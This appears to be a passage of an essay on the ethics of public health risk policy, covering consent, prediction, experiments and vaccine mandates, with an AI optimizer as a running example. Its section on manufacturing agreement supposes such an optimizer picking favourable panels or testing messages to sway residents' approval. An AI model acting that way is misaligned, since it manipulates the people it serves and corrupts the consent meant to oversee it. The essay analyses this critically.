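Zameska (2025) reaches a related conclusion from the ex post side in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*. Suppose you must either fire a revolver, loaded with one bullet in its six chambers, at the person in front of you, or destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing a person. Either way, there is a one-in-six chance that someone dies.

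Zameska argues that you should destroy the box. Contractualists think we owe a justification to actual people, and the person facing the gun certainly exists. If the box is full, the two people have equally strong complaints and you could justify either choice. If the box is empty, firing the gun would endanger a real person without protecting anyone. So destroying the box is the only choice you can be sure of justifying. Zameska calls a position that somebody certainly occupies a "definite standpoint" and gives it priority when the possible harms are equal.

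This offers some support for favouring identified victims, since we know they exist, whereas a safety measure may have nobody to save. But the town knows from the start that Policy A will harm ten people, so this gives it no reason to care less about them before it learns their names.

However, the person facing the gun has five chances in six of being unharmed, and it is hard to see why doubt about the bullet should matter less than doubt about the box. Zameska's view also seems to require destroying the box even if it might hold a hundred people. Zameska grants that this seems extremely implausible, but blames this on contractualists' general refusal to add up complaints.

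### Does a name matter?

Żuradzki thinks a person's surname, identity number or genotype cannot justify saving them instead of someone else, at least when public officials are deciding. In a debate over AIDS in Africa, Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler similarly argued for spending on prevention where it would save more people than treatment, because "statistical lives saved are just as real as identified lives saved".

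Some philosophers defend the preference for identified people by appealing to fairness. Norman Daniels suggests that we should help someone facing certain death before reducing a small risk for each of several others, because concentrated risk is worse. Żuradzki answers with a case in which five men will die unless you act. You can save either Anthony or one of the other four, but you can't tell which of the four it would be. Saving Anthony gives the others no chance, while the alternative gives each of them a one-in-four chance. If fairness means spreading chances, you should save the unidentified man instead of Anthony.

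The sceptics seem right that knowing who the ten are adds nothing to their complaint, but this does not make A any easier to defend, because the complaint is then just as strong when nobody knows who they are. It is more useful to ask whether A sets some residents' interests against others', which a council often learns from a forecast.

Morgan-Knapp (2015) builds on this point in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*. Suppose a limit on pollution gives each of a million people a 1-in-500,000 risk of fatal cancer, so that about two will die. If everyone shares equally in the risks and benefits, everyone can reasonably accept the limit. But people who can expect to lose may reject it. Morgan-Knapp thinks he could similarly reject gas drilling near his home, because he would bear the risks and the gas companies would not pay him. He thinks this answers Fried, who holds that contractualists cannot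 regulate risk without deciding by how many people are helped or harmed.

His rule would permit a risky activity only if nobody could expect to lose from it. In the town, it would forbid A if even one resident had a risk above 2%. Morgan-Knapp recognizes that the rule could forbid too much, since almost any industry has an expected loser somewhere, and better forecasts would reveal more of them. He considers judging whole systems of regulation instead of individual activities, as the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes. Someone who expects to lose from one project may still gain from living in a society that allows many such projects.

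### How well can anyone predict individual harm?

Precision prevention means fitting preventive measures to each person's predicted risk. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, AI could help by combining the effects of many small genetic differences into a single score. Such scores might help people know which symptoms to watch for, help a health service decide whom to screen first, and help identify who is likely to react badly to a drug.

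In 2024, the report found that some of these scores predicted less well than conventional methods. Most of the scores were based on data from people of European ancestry and could perform badly for everyone else, so a programme that relied on them would identify people at high risk in some communities and miss them in others. Known genetic differences also seemed to account for only a small part of the risk of many common diseases. Scientists disagreed about whether larger datasets would solve these problems. The report advised the National Health Service to use the scores for specific purposes and delay a wide rollout.

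Individual benefit is hard to predict as well. *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* (October 2025) gives a 2016 figure that 217 people have to take statins to prevent one non-fatal heart attack. Figures from 2001 suggest that over a programme's first eight years, doctors have to screen 781 women to prevent one death from breast cancer and 1,250 people to prevent one from colorectal cancer. Researchers have long tried to make screening more accurate by adding biological markers, with limited success.

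Even an accurate test would leave most people's fates open when the harm is rare. Suppose a test flags 90% of the residents whom A would harm and correctly clears 90% of the others:

| Test result | Residents | Victims of A among them | Risk | Expected gain under A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 108 | 9 | 8.3% | −3.25 |
| Cleared | 892 | 1 | 0.11% | +0.94 |

Eleven out of twelve flagged residents would be unharmed under A, but each flagged resident has an ex ante complaint of 3.55 against it, far larger than anyone's complaint against B. The test can therefore change the decision with far less accuracy than it would need to predict each person's outcome. The one cleared resident harmed under A would have had good reason to welcome it, given their test result.

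Jorgensen explains in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* that a risk score measures how often something happened to other people in a database who share certain features with a person, and so is not a discovery about that person's own nature. The choice of features can therefore change the score. A resident might belong to an age group with a 2% risk and live on a street with a 0.5% risk. She would prefer B based on the first figure and A based on the second.

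Jorgensen would allow prediction in bail and sentencing only if people know which features count and can deliberately control them. Hardly any medical score could pass that test, because nobody chooses their age or genes. But the town would use its forecast to protect the people it flags, which is easier to justify than using a forecast to lock them up.

### Responsibility and shared protection

Prediction can also change what people think prevention is for. Dockweiler and colleagues consider AI systems that give young people personal advice about alcohol and tobacco. Such a system may learn that a user lives among many shops selling cheap alcohol and adjust its advice, but the shops stay open, and a social cause is treated as one more fact about the user's own risk. The researchers call this the "algorithmic prevention paradox", in which advice becomes better fitted to each individual but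 does less about the causes that people share.

They also suggest that successful personal tools may draw money and attention away from shared measures. This is still a hypothesis, and they set out what evidence would count against it. A government can offer personal advice and also tax alcohol, but shared measures can be hard to replace. *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* cites an analysis in which taxes on sweet drinks reduced sales by 15% on average, whereas attempts to nudge individuals had failed. It also warns that smokers who learn they don't have a high-risk gene may feel protected and keep smoking.

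Insurance is especially vulnerable to prediction because it pools people who do not know which of them will need it. The Ada Lovelace Institute and Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommended a legal ban on British insurers' use of predictive genetic results to replace the industry's voluntary promise.

This could happen to a public measure such as the seat-belt rule. The rule takes 0.2 from each resident and spares ten of them a loss of 50, so it is worth having for anyone whose risk of that loss is above 0.4%. A test as accurate as the one in the table would flag 108 residents, who could each expect to gain about 4 from the rule, and clear 892, who could each expect to lose about 0.14. The total gain would still be 300, and an ex ante contractualist would keep the rule because the flagged residents have much more at stake. But if everyone voted according to their own prospects, the town would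 reject it by 892 votes to 108.

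## Can anything stand in for individual consent?

If the town votes down the seat-belt rule by 892 to 108, the 108 lose a protection without having agreed to lose it. A surgeon, by contrast, needs permission from the patient having the operation, however many other patients approve of it.

In *Some limits of informed consent*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that asking for consent gives patients reasonable assurance that nobody is deceiving or coercing them, provided they can get more information if they want it and change their minds later. She prefers this simpler explanation to the usual one, that consent respects a patient's autonomy, because writers on ethics have used "autonomy" for so many things, from independence to self-knowledge. *Is respect for autonomy defensible?* accepts her criticism of the usual explanation but finds her replacement inadequate.

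O'Neill thinks informed consent is useless for choosing public health policies, because these have to be the same for everyone. The Oviedo Convention, a European treaty on medicine and human rights, makes some allowance for this. It requires free and informed consent to any health intervention, but *Mandatory Vaccination during the Period of a Pandemic* points out that it also permits restrictions on that right to protect public health.

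Requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto, as in the fluoridation dispute, and would also favour whatever policy came first. If the ten know who they are, they will veto policy A, and the town will go on doing nothing. But if A has been in force for years, any of the 990 could veto its repeal, and the ten would go on losing. In either case, nobody need have consented to the existing arrangement. Kalle Grill's *Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent* notes that what counts as imposing a cost always depends on a baseline, which a theory of justice has to supply. Many people think harming someone is worse than failing to help them. That view gives some priority to doing nothing, but none to an old policy that is still harming people.

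Philosophers have proposed several substitutes for individual consent. A substitute might give permission, so that the policy no longer wrongs the person it affects, or it might only be evidence that the policy is reasonable. The difference matters most to someone with good reason to refuse the policy.

### Tacit consent

John Locke argued in 1690 that people can consent without saying so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) explains that he thought merely being within a country's territory expressed willing submission to its government. On this view, residents who dislike a policy have agreed to it by not moving away.

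David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1752) that conduct can imply consent only if people think the matter depends on their choice. Most people believe they owe obedience because of where they were born. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on each day's wages cannot easily leave. Hume compared him to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and could escape the captain's authority only by jumping into the sea. People also go on living under usurpers, so if residence were consent, they would have consented to tyranny too.

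Silence can still be a form of consent in the right circumstances. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* quotes the philosopher's definition of consenting as giving someone else a special right to act where normally only you are free to act. If the chair of a meeting proposes a new date and asks for objections, the members who say nothing have agreed to it. But this holds only if they know that silence counts as agreement, have enough time to object, and can do so easily and without suffering for it. Living in a country rarely meets these conditions.

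The town could meet them by writing to every resident, explaining the 1% risk of losing 50, and exempting anyone who replied within a month. Those who read the letter and did nothing would have given real permission. But the council could not exempt anyone from an additive in the water supply, so it would learn very little from a resident's silence.

O'Neill gives a reason to doubt that residents could instead agree in advance to whatever the optimizer chooses. Some parents whose children had died at Alder Hey, a hospital in Liverpool, had agreed that doctors could remove tissue, but objected when they learned that doctors had taken whole organs. Organs are made of tissue, but agreeing to one thing does not mean agreeing to everything that follows from it. Likewise, residents who vote to let an AI maximize the town's welfare have not necessarily consented to A, even if maximizing welfare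 requires A.

### Hypothetical consent

When a patient is unconscious, doctors often try to work out what she would have wanted. John Rawls also used hypothetical agreement, to find fair principles for a whole society. He asked what people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents or social position. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he wrote that a society governed by such principles comes "as close as a society can to being a voluntary scheme".

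Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Suppose that on Monday I would have sold you a painting for $100 because I didn't know what it was worth. If I learn on Tuesday that it is valuable, you cannot make me sell it for $100 on Wednesday by pointing out that I would have accepted that price on Monday. The ten are in the same position once a forecast has identified them. They might well have agreed to A before the forecast, when they had the same prospects as everyone else, but nobody asked them.

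Rawls's defenders can reply that he never meant the agreement to bind anyone. It is a way to work out what is fair by preventing people from tailoring the rules to their own advantage. This is a good reply, but it means that hypothetical consent is evidence about fairness and does not provide permission.

Even as evidence, it depends heavily on how we set up the choice. Harsanyi's imagined choosers would take A for its higher average, whereas Rawls's guard against the worst outcome and would take B if they applied the same reasoning to the town. (Rawls intended his argument for a society's basic institutions, not for single measures.)

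An AI with enough data might instead predict how each resident would answer if asked. This is more like the case of the unconscious patient, because it relies on attitudes the person actually has. But the doctor relies on prediction because she cannot ask the patient, whereas the council can usually ask residents. Even an accurate prediction also gives the resident no opportunity to refuse.

### A refusal that doesn't count

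In *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, David Estlund (2005) notes that, on the usual view, agreeing to obey someone has no force if, for example, they threatened you into it, but refusing always has force, whatever your reasons. He suggests that a refusal can also be void if it is morally wrong. The person who refused then has the same duty to obey as if they had agreed. Estlund calls this "normative consent".

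In Estlund's example, a flight attendant trying to help the injured after a plane crash tells a passenger, Joe, to do as she says, and he refuses. Estlund thinks it would be strange if Joe could escape a duty to obey her just by being despicable. The duty holds even if she makes a modest mistake, such as sending Joe for bandages when it would be wiser to secure drinking water first. It also doesn't matter whether she asked for his agreement, because refusing would have made no difference.

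Critics may say that consent is unnecessary here, since whatever makes it wrong to refuse could explain the duty by itself. Estlund answers that whether refusing is wrong and whether the duty exists are separate questions. A passenger in your car may be wrong to refuse to follow your requests about looking after the car, even if you have no authority over him yet.

Estlund also admits that some wrongful refusals still count. If you have often lent a friend your car, she may be wrong not to lend you hers, but you still may not take it. Sex without consent is impermissible even if the refusal broke a promise. But a roommate who never lets you play the stereo eventually loses the power to forbid it. Estlund does not know exactly which wrongful refusals count, but he points out that authority only puts people under a duty to obey, and does not permit anyone to interfere with their bodies or property.

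This limits what normative consent can do for an optimizer. Residents who wrongly reject the council's authority might still have a duty to obey a seat-belt rule, which requires them to do something. But normative consent does not clearly permit the council to put something into their bodies, as fluoridation does and policy A may do, even if it would be wrong to refuse. It is also hard to see why the ten would be wrong to refuse to lose 50 each so that other people can gain 1. Henry Richardson, one of the critics Estlund answers in *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson* (2011), doubts that Estlund has shown that citizens have a duty to consent even to ordinary political authority.

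### Group consent

Some opponents of paternalism, including Joel Feinberg and Gerald Dworkin, argue that a measure is not paternalistic if its purpose is to benefit the majority who want it. Dworkin gave fluoridation as an example. Grill replies that the minority still lose an option against their will, whatever the measure's purpose. He then considers when we may treat a divided group as if it had consented.

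A group's consent cannot depend only on what share of its members agree, because a million people who never gamble cannot make a gambling ban consensual by supporting it for the gamblers' own good. But if only members who want the ban for their own sake count towards the share, adding people who support it for others' sake can end the group's consent. Suppose the threshold is 70%, and that of 24 people, 20 are addicts who want the ban for themselves, two love gambling and oppose it, and two hardly ever gamble but support it to help the addicts. The group consents, with 83%. If five more people join who support the ban only to help others, the share falls to 69% and the group no longer consents. If four more opponents join instead, the share is 71% and the group still consents. Grill therefore considers leaving people who support the ban only to help others out of the calculation, or giving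 them less weight.

Counting supporters also ignores how much each person has at stake. Grill imagines Spartan warriors who spend their afternoons relaxing in a courtyard. Banning this would barely benefit the 81% who favour a ban, but the other 19% could not bear their training without those afternoons. In his Athenian case, 81% of the warriors are desperate for a courtyard where they can talk, and the 19% who object on principle would lose almost nothing. A rule requiring 80% support treats both groups as consenting, though this seems plausible only for the Athenians.

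So Grill takes costs and benefits into account. He acknowledges that the rule becomes ordinary cost-benefit analysis if we count everyone's net gains and losses, including gains to people who refuse and losses to people who agree. The town would then "consent" to A because of its high total, which is also why the optimizer chose it.

As a compromise, Grill also suggests requiring a large majority but adjusting each person's share by their stake. If the adjustment is proportional, the winners count for 990 and the ten for 500. Support for A is then about 66%, which is below 80%, although 99% of residents favour it. This seems better than counting everyone equally. But an 80% requirement means that gains must be at least four times as large as losses, which is equivalent to giving each unit of loss a weight of 4. Group consent can be useful evidence of how much people want a policy, but it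 does not mean that the ten have given permission. Grill himself says that talk of group consent is only metaphorical.

### Doing one's share

Another approach replaces consent with a duty. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation*, H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that when people restrict their own liberty in a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. This helps explain what is wrong with leaving your own children unvaccinated and relying on other families' vaccinated children to protect them. O'Neill observes that some British parents did this with measles until vaccination rates fell and the protection weakened.

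In Robert Nozick's best-known objection, some residents of a neighbourhood of 365 people set up a public address system and assign each resident a day to play records and tell stories. After 138 days, it is your turn. Nozick thought you would not have to give up a day, even if you had sometimes enjoyed listening, because people cannot create an obligation for you by giving you things you never asked for.

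Defenders of fairness can reply that protection from disease is far more important than entertainment, and that nobody can provide it alone. *Multiple Principles of Political Obligation* (Klosko, 2004) also combines fairness with a natural duty of justice and a principle of the common good, so that fairness doesn't have to justify everything a state does.

The argument is weaker for some contributions than for others. *Is there a duty to participate in digital epidemiology?* (Mittelstadt, Benzler and colleagues, 2018) discusses whether people have a moral duty to let researchers study disease using their online data. On one view it describes, free-riding is unfair only if a new contributor would reduce the burden on existing ones. Sharing my data does not usually reduce how much of yours researchers need. Others appeal to solidarity with future patients, but Barbara Prainsack and Alena Buyx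 deny that public benefit alone creates a duty to take part.

In the town, fairness could justify asking every resident to bear the 0.2 burden of the seat-belt rule, at least if their risks are similar. It could not justify A, because a burden of 50 is not a fair share for anyone when the others bear nothing. Even where people have a duty of fairness to contribute, the duty gives them a reason to do so but does not mean they have given permission, and it leaves open whether the town may force them.

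### When the policy is also an experiment

An optimizer often can't predict what a policy will do. It can test the policy by treating people differently and comparing the results, but the policy is then also an experiment. Consent requirements are normally stricter in research than in government. The Nuremberg Code calls the voluntary consent of human subjects "absolutely essential" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*).

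Suppose nobody knows yet that A will harm ten residents. A trial on 100 people chosen at random would have about a 35% chance of including none of the ten, and A would look harmless. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten, the town would need to enrol about 260 people. On average, two or three of those people would lose 50. So a trial large enough to detect a rare harm will usually hurt someone.

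Some policies can't be tested on individuals separately. A randomized trial of fluoridation, for example, would have to assign whole water supplies. In a cluster-randomized trial, researchers randomly assign whole groups, such as hospitals or villages, to different policies. In the REDUCE MRSA trial, published in 2013, researchers assigned 43 American hospitals to one of three methods of preventing infection in intensive care. The most successful method, washing every patient with antiseptic and putting antibiotic ointment in their nose, cut bloodstream infections by 44%. The trial covered more than 70,000 patients, and an ethics board had waived the requirement for their individual consent.

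Coughlin (2006), in *Ethical issues in epidemiologic research and public health practice*, explains that researchers may get such a waiver only if asking for consent is impractical, the risks are minimal, and an independent committee has considered the risks and benefits. The Ottawa Statement, a 2012 set of guidelines for cluster trials, takes a similar approach. It also warns that a hospital director or village leader who allows a trial cannot consent for the individuals in it.

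A waiver is a judgement that a study may go ahead without consent, so it does not provide anyone's permission. A trial of B would probably qualify for a waiver, but a trial of A would not once anyone suspected a 1% risk of losing 50.

Under these rules, a council may be free to introduce an untested policy for everyone, but need consent or a waiver to try it on half the town and measure the effect. Michelle Meyer and colleagues (2019) found a similar attitude among the public in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, which reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist and can print it on their badges or hang it on the wall. People objected more to randomly assigning patients to the two versions to see which worked better than to using either version for everyone. Some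 thought a policy needed consent if it applied to half the patients but not if it applied to them all, though this belief explained only part of the stronger objection to the experiment.

Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn suspected that the finding came partly from comparing averages. If 30% of people dislike the badges and a different 30% dislike the posters, each policy has 70% support, but 60% of people dislike something in the trial. In their own studies of experiments by companies, people disliked an experiment no more than the worst policy in it. Patrick Heck, Meyer and colleagues (2020) responded by asking the same people about both policies and the trial. Across five studies with 1,955 participants, people often disapproved of the trial while approving of both policies. In 2023, Nina Mazar and colleagues questioned whether this aversion holds in other settings.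 Some people seem to object to experiments as such, but it is unclear how common this is.

Their objection is weak if both policies are acceptable. Each person in the trial gets something the council could have given them anyway, and the town learns which policy works better. A system that never stops experimenting is more worrying. An ethics committee can review a trial with a fixed plan and an end date, but not thousands of small changes every week. The committee would have to decide in advance what the system may vary and how much worse off it may leave anyone.

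### How to manufacture agreement

If an optimizer may adopt only policies that enough people approve of, it can look for a better policy or for a way to get more people to approve. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) examines how someone might bias an AI that is supposed to follow society's values. The AI's designers must decide whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them. They cannot settle these questions by consulting society's values, because the answers determine what those values turn out to be.

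Each decision creates an opportunity for manipulation. Designers can exclude their opponents, ask loaded questions or draw voting districts to suit themselves. Someone could also change the population after the system is running. In Baum's most extreme example, a person kills everyone who disagrees with him, and an AI designed to follow the values of everyone alive then follows those of the survivors, who all agree with him. Few systems of this kind were in use when Baum wrote, so most of his evidence comes from human politics, such as voter suppression and sham elections.

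The choice of whom to ask can matter even when nobody intends to cheat. Suppose the ten all come from one street of 20, everyone on that street opposes A, and everyone else supports it. A random panel of 30 residents has about a 54% chance of including nobody from the street, in which case it will support A unanimously. An optimizer that was able to choose between several panels could easily find one that agreed.

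Residents will also probably answer differently if they are told "A benefits 99% of residents" than if they are told "A will seriously harm ten of your neighbours", even though both are true. A system that tested thousands of messages could learn which true statements persuade which residents.

Baum does not think all attempts to change people's values are bad. Teaching ethics changes them, for instance. So designers need a separate standard to tell good influence from bad. O'Neill's account of consent offers a partial one. We can ask whether residents could easily have found out what a message left out, and whether they could still change their minds after learning it. A resident who heard only the first statement about A would have a good case for withdrawing their agreement.

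This test is less useful against slow influence. People who have been poor for a long time sometimes adapt by wanting less, and might sincerely accept a bad bargain even with full information. But it would help if the people who choose the panel and write the questions had nothing to gain from approval, and if they included people from the street where the losses will fall.

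## When may a measure be compulsory, and when must people be able to opt out?

A council cannot get the ten's permission for policy A by asking other people, however it arranges its panels. But it may not need their permission if the ten can opt out. If the council knows who they are and exempts them, the other 990 residents still gain 1 each, and the ten get 0 instead of losing 50, so the total rises from 490 to 990. An optimizer that could grant exemptions would choose this version of A over both B and the original A. The strongest complaint against it would come from the ten, who each miss out on only the 0.3 they would have gained under B.

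The exemptions need not be perfectly accurate. The test that flags nine of the ten victims also flags 99 people whom A would not harm. If the council exempts everyone it flags, 891 residents gain 1 and one loses 50, for a total of 841. The 99 miss a small gain unnecessarily, but nine people avoid a large loss. Exemptions based on a weak test, however, can do more harm than good. If the council knew only that seven of the ten victims lived in one half of the town, exempting that half would cut the total from 490 to 497 − 150 = 347, because people with a 1.4% risk still gain from A on average.

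So the conflict between the ten and everyone else persists only if nobody can identify the ten in time or if the measure is indivisible, like fluoride in a water main. Vaccination is partly divisible because each person can refuse the injection, but herd protection depends on how many people refuse.

### How many people can refuse a vaccine?

Epidemiologists use R0 for the average number of people whom one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. If a share v of the population is immune, each case infects about R0 × (1 − v) others. An outbreak dies out when that number is below 1, which happens when

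v > 1 − 1/R0.

The usual estimates of R0 for measles run from 12 to 18, which puts the herd immunity threshold between about 92% and 94%. Two doses of the vaccine protect about 97% of the people who receive them, so roughly 95% to 97% of the population has to be vaccinated to reach that threshold.

The threshold leaves some room for refusals. With an R0 of 15, a town of 1,000 can have 66 people without immunity and still meet it. If babies, people with immune disorders and people for whom the vaccine failed account for 50 of them, another 16 residents could refuse for any reason. As refusals rise past 16, outbreaks gradually become larger and more likely.

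The formula holds only if people mix at random, but families who refuse vaccines often live near one another and use the same schools. Suppose 1,000 children attend ten schools of 100, and 50 of the children are unvaccinated, so overall coverage is 95% however they are distributed. If each school has five unvaccinated children, a child with measles infects 15 × 0.05 = 0.75 others on average, and the outbreak fades. If all 50 attend one school and its pupils mix mainly with each other, the first case there infects 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 others on average.

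Religious exemptions were clustered in New York before the state abolished them in 2019. The federal appeals court ruling in *Miller v. McDonald* (2d Cir. 2026) gives the figures legislators considered. Only 1.53% of students in private and parochial schools had a religious exemption, but in six schools in Rockland County, the centre of a measles outbreak, the share was as high as 20%. At least 170 schools in the state had immunization rates below 70%. Health officials traced 44 measles cases to one child with a religious exemption, and 26 of the people infected were students who also had one. A limit on exemptions in each school would address clustering better than a statewide limit, but a child's chance of an exemption would then depend on who their classmates were.

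### Arguments for vaccine mandates

Most defenders of mandates begin with harm to others. John Stuart Mill held that a society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to somebody else, and an unvaccinated person can infect a baby who is too young for the vaccine. But most people who refuse a vaccine never infect anyone, and Humanist Perspectives' *Vaccination and the freedom to choose* objects that it is sometimes hard to identify a distinct, serious harm from any one person's refusal.

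Governments already regulate small contributions to large harms, though. No single car's exhaust gives anyone asthma, yet every driver has to meet the same emission limits. The case of the New York child also shows that one infection can lead to dozens of others. But the argument from harm is only as strong as the risk to other people. It doesn't support a mandate for the tetanus vaccine, because tetanus isn't contagious, and it only weakly supports a measles mandate where nearly everyone has chosen to be vaccinated.

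The argument that it is unfair to rely on other families' vaccinated children still applies in such a place. Parents who sincerely believe that the vaccine is dangerous are not trying to exploit anyone, but they still benefit from herd protection. However, fairness does not require them to contribute by vaccinating their children. They could instead pay a fee towards the vaccination programme, just as some countries have let conscientious objectors do civilian work in place of military service. Rich families could pay the fee more easily, unless it rose with income. Fairness therefore seems to be a better reason for charging parents who refuse than for keeping their children out of school.

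Compulsion also requires that no gentler measure would work as well. Moorthy (2020), in *Compulsory COVID-19 Vaccination*, accepts it only as a last resort. This condition matters in practice because many unvaccinated children have parents who never refused vaccination. According to AONL's *Vaccine exemptions increase among kindergartners, CDC says*, a nursing organization's summary of federal data, 92.4% of American kindergartners had their required measles shots in the 2025–26 school year, and 4.2% had an exemption from a school vaccine requirement. At least 3.4% therefore had neither the measles shots nor an exemption. If reminders and free clinics reached all of them, national coverage would rise to 95.8% without anyone losing the right to refuse. That would not be enough in Idaho, where 17.5% of kindergartners have exemptions.

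### The objection from bodily integrity

Most people think a government may tax someone to pay for another person's dialysis but may not take one of the taxpayer's kidneys. If bodies have this special protection, the benefit to others may not be enough to justify a vaccine mandate, because a vaccine goes into a person's body and nobody can take it out.

One reply is that a mandate enforced by a fine does not force an injection on anyone, since people can refuse it and pay. That reply is good if the fine is small but poor if people who refuse lose their careers, because a penalty that large leaves them no acceptable alternative.

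The philosopher Tom Douglas questions whether bodily integrity is as special as the objection requires. Many people who opposed vaccine mandates during the pandemic had accepted lockdowns, which restricted movement and left some people at greater risk of domestic abuse. Douglas doubts that regulators would approve a vaccine with side effects as bad as those of a lockdown. He notes that philosophers usually say the right to bodily integrity is strong because our bodies are closely connected to our selves, but he questions whether this makes it stronger than the rights to move about and meet other people.

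The size of the intrusion also matters. Removing a kidney requires major surgery and is permanent, whereas a measles injection usually leaves a sore arm and protects the person who receives it. So the objection does not seem to rule out all mandates, but it does give strong reasons not to vaccinate anyone by force, to keep penalties moderate, and to exempt people whom the vaccine is likely to injure. This medical exemption is like exempting the ten from policy A.

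### The intervention ladder

In its 2007 report on public health, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics arranged government measures on a ladder. The higher the rung, the stronger the justification a government needs. Hampshire County Council in England attached a copy to one of its decisions. From the bottom up, the rungs are as follows, with vaccination as the example:

| Rung | What it could mean for vaccination |
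|---|---|
| Do nothing, or monitor | Count how many children have had the vaccine |
| Provide information | Write to parents |
| Enable choice | Open free clinics in the evenings |
| Change the default | Book an appointment that parents can cancel |
| Offer incentives | Give a voucher to families who attend |
| Use disincentives | Charge families who refuse |
| Restrict choice | Keep unvaccinated children out of school |
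| Eliminate choice | Vaccinate by force |

Dawson (2016) argues in *Snakes and Ladders* that the ladder is not a useful model, is likely to produce poor decisions, and conflicts with the values the report endorses. In a measles outbreak, officials who felt bound to try each rung in turn could spend months on leaflets while children fell ill.

The ladder's designers also assumed that every step up reduces people's autonomy. *A balanced intervention ladder* (2015) proposes a two-sided ladder, on which a measure can increase or reduce autonomy. A child paralysed by polio has fewer choices in life than a child whose parents had to accept a vaccine. This point is strongest for young children, who don't make the choice themselves even when vaccination is voluntary.

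In its blog post *Public health ten years on*, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics treats even critical references to its report as evidence of the report's lasting influence. The report's intervention ladder does prompt officials to consider whether a milder measure would do. But it ranks methods, and the same method can leave people with very different amounts of freedom. Changing the default is on a low rung, yet people have less control under a default that nobody has heard of than under a legal requirement that any parent can opt out of by signing a form.

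### What courts have allowed

In 1902, during a smallpox outbreak, the board of health in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered adults to be vaccinated. Henning Jacobson, a pastor who said that an earlier vaccination had made him ill, refused and was fined $5. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the US Supreme Court upheld the law by seven votes to two. It held that states could require vaccination of adults who were fit for it, and suggested that it would protect someone whose health made the procedure dangerous. The law did not let officials vaccinate Jacobson by force.

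In 1927, the Court extended *Jacobson* to uphold the forced sterilization of Carrie Buck, whom Virginia had labelled "feeble-minded". That decision is a good reason to interpret *Jacobson* narrowly.

The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar result in *Vavřička v. Czech Republic* (2021). Czech law requires parents to have their children vaccinated against nine diseases. Pavel Vavřička refused some of the vaccines for his two children, and the authorities fined him about €110. Other families complained that nursery schools turned their children away. By 16 votes to one, the judges found no violation of the right to private life. They cited social solidarity with children who cannot have the vaccines, and noted that the fine was moderate, that the authorities could not vaccinate anyone by force, and that the children could still go to primary school. Czech law also allowed exemptions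 for medical reasons and, in rare cases, for conscience.

American courts have recently been considering whether states must exempt religious objectors from vaccine mandates. New York fined three Amish schools a total of $118,000 for admitting unvaccinated children. In December 2025 the Supreme Court set aside a ruling in the state's favour and told the Second Circuit to reconsider in light of a case that let religious parents withdraw their children from lessons using certain storybooks. According to *Vaccines, Religious Liberty, and the GVR As Doctrinal Signal*, the Court had never before set aside a judgment upholding a vaccine mandate without religious exemptions.

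The Second Circuit upheld New York's law again in June 2026. The parents argued that vaccination burdens them more than a storybook does, because they can counter a storybook's lesson at home but cannot reverse a vaccination. The judges replied that the storybook case protects parents from interference with a child's religious upbringing, and that a vaccine requirement is a different kind of burden, even if it is a heavier one. They may have read the precedent correctly, but their reply does little to answer the parents' moral complaint, which is about how heavy the burden is.

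The parents also said that a tiny, isolated community adds little to New York's overall risk. The judges answered that almost no children in these schools had been vaccinated, so the schools were the kind of cluster that worried legislators. In December 2026 the Supreme Court turned down James Childs, a father in Maine who wanted a religious exemption for his son. Robinson reports in *The States Where Parents Can’t Claim Religious Vaccine Exemptions* that Childs has been paying for a remote learning programme since August.

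### American exemptions in 2025 and 2026

Every American state requires some vaccines for school, but KFF's *State and Local Policies on School Vaccine Requirements* (2026), by a health research organization, shows how much the requirement varies:

| State | How parents can refuse for non-medical reasons |
|---|---|
| Arizona, Idaho, Oklahoma, Texas | Submit a form |
| Washington | Submit a form for religious reasons; receive counselling first for personal ones |
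| Oregon | Receive counselling about the risks and benefits |
| Mississippi | Apply to the state health department, for religious reasons only |
| California, Connecticut, Maine, New York | Generally not possible |

So Idaho's "requirement" is really an opt-out, while Maine's is a mandate. Exemption rates differ accordingly. Advisory Board (2026), a health care research firm, reports rates below 1% in the four states in the last row and in West Virginia.

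Since 2025 at least nine states have made non-medical exemptions easier to get. Texas now lets parents download the form, which they previously had to request in writing. In January 2025, West Virginia's governor ordered officials to allow religious exemptions, but these are on hold while the state's highest court considers the matter.

Florida has tried to go furthest. Its leaders began a campaign against school mandates in the summer of 2025, but it had stalled in the legislature by the end of April 2026, according to KFF Health News' *Efforts To End School Vaccine Mandates Hit a Wall in Florida*. In August the state turned to a change it could make without legislators. The rule proposed in the Florida Department of Health's *Immunization Requirements* would end the requirement for every school vaccine that state law does not itself mandate, such as chickenpox. The measles and polio vaccines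 would remain compulsory. The first version also let parents opt out on moral or ethical grounds, but the department later removed that exemption, according to Sexton's *Exemption for moral, ethical beliefs zapped from DeSantis administration’s proposed vax rule* (2026). A hearing on a challenge by physicians begins on December 14, according to WUSF's *Hearing for physicians' challenge to end vaccine requirements set for Dec. 14-18* (2026).

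The federal government cannot set school vaccination requirements, but many states had tied theirs to federal recommendations. In January 2026 the federal government cut the number of diseases covered by routine childhood vaccination from 17 to 11, and a judge then put the change on hold, as KFF's *The Court’s Opening Shot on Federal Vaccine Policy Changes* explains. By the end of July, 29 states and Washington, D.C., had stopped following federal recommendations for at least one childhood vaccine.

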